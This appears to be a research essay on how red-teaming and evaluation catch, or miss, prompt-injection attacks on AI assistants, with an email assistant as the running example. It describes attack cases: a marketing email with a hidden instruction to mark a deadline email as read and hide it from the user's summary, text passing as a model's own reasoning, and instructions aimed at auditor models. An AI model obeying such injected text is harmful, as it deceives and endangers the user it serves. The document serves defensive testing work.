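If a model is trained on one injection and tested on the same injection in capital letters, the second attack is not unforeseen, but it is harder to say how different an attack must be to count as unforeseen. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on about 69% of 560 tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

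The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three attacks that neither copy had seen. The most effective of these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy on 11. The tasks were chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The difference could be chance, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

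They attribute this to both attackers finding a trick and repeating it. The two programs reward variety but measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer had satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A held-out set drawn from such a collection would consist mostly of tricks the model had already encountered. Damianakis and Psounis found similar repetition in two other attackers. One technique appeared in 93% of PIMiner's successes, and each of five techniques appeared in at least 76% of AutoDojo's.

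Holding whole families of attack out of training is a stricter test, but it can still be easy to pass. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of a model's internals. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings, and 96.4% when trained on the plain requests alone. Either it had learned something general about harmful requests, or the jailbreaks in the test added little that was new to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied the training data but kept the attacks the same.

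Saying what was new about an attack is more useful than just calling it "unforeseen". To support a claim that the email assistant resists new *techniques*, a supplier should leave every example of one technique out of training, however it is worded, then test the assistant on that technique, and repeat this for each technique on the list. With the 34 techniques in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, that means 34 rounds of training. Even 34 good results would cover only techniques that somebody has named, and one that nobody has named yet may resemble none of them. A claim about new entry points needs a test on an entry point that was absent from training, such as calendar invitations.

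The result depends on how finely attacks are classified, as it did for the estimates of undiscovered attacks. Damianakis and Psounis's own attacker succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques (91%) but 78 of the 132 finer types (59%). The other 54 types may not work on that model, or the attacker may have failed to make them work.

### Results on later models

OpenAI has continued to train and test with GPT-Red. Bao's Chinese news report on the October 2026 release of GPT-6 to ChatGPT users, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the company's scores for two models. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for keeping to the right instructions in a chat and 97.13% for resisting injections in outside content. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%.

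A score of 99.99% leaves hardly any room for the next model to improve, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in July that OpenAI's models had saturated the commonly used tests. The scores for outside content are more informative because they leave roughly 3% to 4% for improvement. But these tests also used GPT-Red's methods, so they have the same weakness as the repeated contest.

Public contests test models against attackers who did not take part in the training. Gray Swan's newest contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and covered 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 of them for an even chance of breaking the most resistant model and about six for the least resistant. The best models therefore resist unfamiliar attackers well, but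 people can still break them. The 0.3% isn't comparable with the 0.5% from 2025 because the contests used different tasks.

A falling break rate could partly reflect weaker attackers, because the people attacking also change. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn he thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

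Gray Swan's largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, released new scenarios every week until early November 2026. This is sensible because neither the models' developers nor the participants can prepare for a scenario they haven't seen, but someone at Gray Swan still had to think of each one.

### What the failure test leaves out

One scenario from the 2025 contest uses almost the same email assistant. A user asks it to check for urgent messages. The attacker has sent an email that looks like marketing but contains a hidden instruction to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the assistant follows the instruction and gives the user an answer that looks normal.

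Participants could win with this attack because Dziemian and colleagues had already thought of the harm. They wrote a program to check for that exact action, and a judge model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on whether it hid the attack. If a participant had made the assistant misstate the deadline without marking anything as read, the program would have recorded a failed attack. A supplier that tested only for forwarded mail would miss the hidden deadline.

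A little arithmetic shows why more testing doesn't cure this. Let h be the chance that a run causes a certain harm, and r the chance that the failure test recognises the harm when it happens. The expected number of reports in n runs is

n × h × r.

If 100,000 runs hide a deadline 100 times and r is zero, the testers will get no reports, and a million runs won't give them any either. The rule of three changes in the same way. For a test without failures, the 95% limit on the harm rate becomes

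h ≈ 3/(n × r).

With 2,000 clean attempts by email, the limit is 0.15% if the test detects every case and 3% if it detects one in 20. If it detects only one in 1,000, the limit is above 100%, so the clean result rules nothing out. For a harm that nobody had named, r, the share of cases the test detects, is often close to zero, and the testers cannot measure it.

Automated attackers make a poor test worse by exploiting it. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker's score depended on how likely the model was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised its score but revealed little about the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

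### Ways to widen the test

Human testers with loose instructions can report harms that no rule describes, but most contests give them little reason to. The organisers pay for listed actions in listed scenarios, so a participant who notices an unlisted harm loses time by pursuing it.

An option that takes less work is to read some of the runs that the failure test marked as clean. If a careful reader checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing objectionable, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that this reader would object to something in fewer than 1% of the runs marked clean. The reader has to see the assistant's actions as well as its answer, because a hidden deadline doesn't show up in the answer.

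Developers can also pay people to find unforeseen failures. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost described a scheme that paid people to find web pages a classifier got wrong, and paid more for errors made with high confidence. They called these errors unknown unknowns, because nobody has a reason to check a high-confidence answer. But the researchers had already decided what the classifier was meant to detect, so the errors were new ways of producing a failure they had already named.

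Modern bounties mostly work the same way. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed models with safeguards, including outsiders in Anthropic's bounty programme, and a minority came from published papers. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers, and some combined several techniques. This is a good record of finding attacks that academic lists lack. To find harms nobody has named, a bounty would also have to reward reports outside its stated rules. A person would then have to decide whether each report describes a real harm, which could lead to disputes that companies may dislike.

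An auditing model can do some of the reading if the developer gives it complete records of the assistant's work and a broad instruction, such as to report anything the user would object to. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain a harm nobody had named, and that the auditing model flags half of those and 2% of the rest. Someone can then read the flagged records, about 205 instead of 10,000, in an afternoon or two and find five of the ten harmful runs.

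The audit has two weaknesses, though. An auditing model from the same family as the assistant may classify the same things as harmless. Any auditing model also reads the hostile email, which is part of the record. The audit therefore adds another entry point to the list, because a stranger can address instructions to the auditor as well as the assistant.

Monitoring and incident reports can reveal harms that no tester had thought of, because they start from what happened to somebody. Most sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) start instead from a failure that OpenAI had named in advance, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, dishonesty about coding work or unintended messages between agents. A few draw on real use. One covers cases that users flagged, and another tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the company's own traffic with its coding agent. But OpenAI places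 the user-flagged cases under hallucinations, so they measure a failure it had already named. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a similar test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds monitoring after release and a process for responding to and disclosing incidents. Incident records can correct a list based on experts' worries, as OWASP's records did for misinformation.

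The drawback is that somebody has to suffer the harm first and notice it. A user who misses a deadline will probably blame a busy week or a lost email. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment a condition of success in their contest because users tend to see only the final answer. For the same reason, a supplier that gets no complaints about hidden messages can't conclude that none were hidden. It would have to compare the assistant's summaries with the mailbox, which it will do only if someone has already thought of the possibility.

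### Four methods on one email assistant

The four methods of testing leave different things open, so each gives its own kind of surprise a chance to appear.

| Method | What the testers fix in advance | Surprises it can reveal | Surprises it can't reveal | What a clean result permits them to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration-based testing | Entry points, attacks and harms | A known attack that still works, or an entry point that nobody had tested | Techniques and harms missing from the list | "These attacks, at these entry points, did not cause these harms in this version." |
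| Fuzzing | Starting prompts, ways of changing them, entry points and the failure test | Odd wordings, formats and encodings that a person would hardly try | Attacks its changes can't produce, and harms its failure test doesn't recognise | "On prompts from this generator, the rate of these failures is probably below a stated limit." |
| Capability elicitation | Tasks, tools, budget and scoring | A named ability that is stronger than earlier tests suggested | Abilities that no task calls for | "With these methods and this budget, the model did not complete these tasks." |
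| Automated red-teaming | Goals, places for the attack, the attacker's powers and the failure test | New wordings, new combinations and sometimes a new technique | Harms that earn no reward, and entry points outside the exercise | "This attacker, with this budget, did not achieve these goals." |

The limit for fuzzing assumes that a fixed generator produces each prompt independently. A fuzzer that learns from its results breaks this assumption, so it would need one of the corrected estimates.

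Automated red-teaming has the best record of finding new techniques. GPT-Red and a group of outside researchers discovered that text could pass for a model's own reasoning. Before then, a tester working from a list would have had no entry for this attack, and a fuzzer that reworded known injections might have produced something similar only by luck.

A plain list does better with attacks that combine entry points, such as the delayed attack through the assistant's notes that GPT-Red's rules seem to exclude. The main advantage of a list is that a tester doesn't need creativity to think of such an attack. They can pair up the entry points, notice that nobody has tried email followed by notes, and try it.

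Elicitation instead tests for dangerous abilities in the model itself. If the supplier later lets the assistant run code, and a new version of the model turns out to be good at breaking into servers, tests for forwarded mail won't detect that skill. A team that elicits hacking skills from each new version could find out before release. Like HAWK, elicitation would still miss an ability for which nobody had written a task.

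None of the four methods would find the hidden deadline unless the failure test covered it or a person read the records. The supplier could still have prevented part of this harm without foreseeing the attack. The checking program described earlier lets the assistant read mail but not change anything in the mailbox, so no email can get the deadline message marked as read. The message stays unread in the inbox, where the user may still see it, but the program can't make the assistant mention it in the summary.
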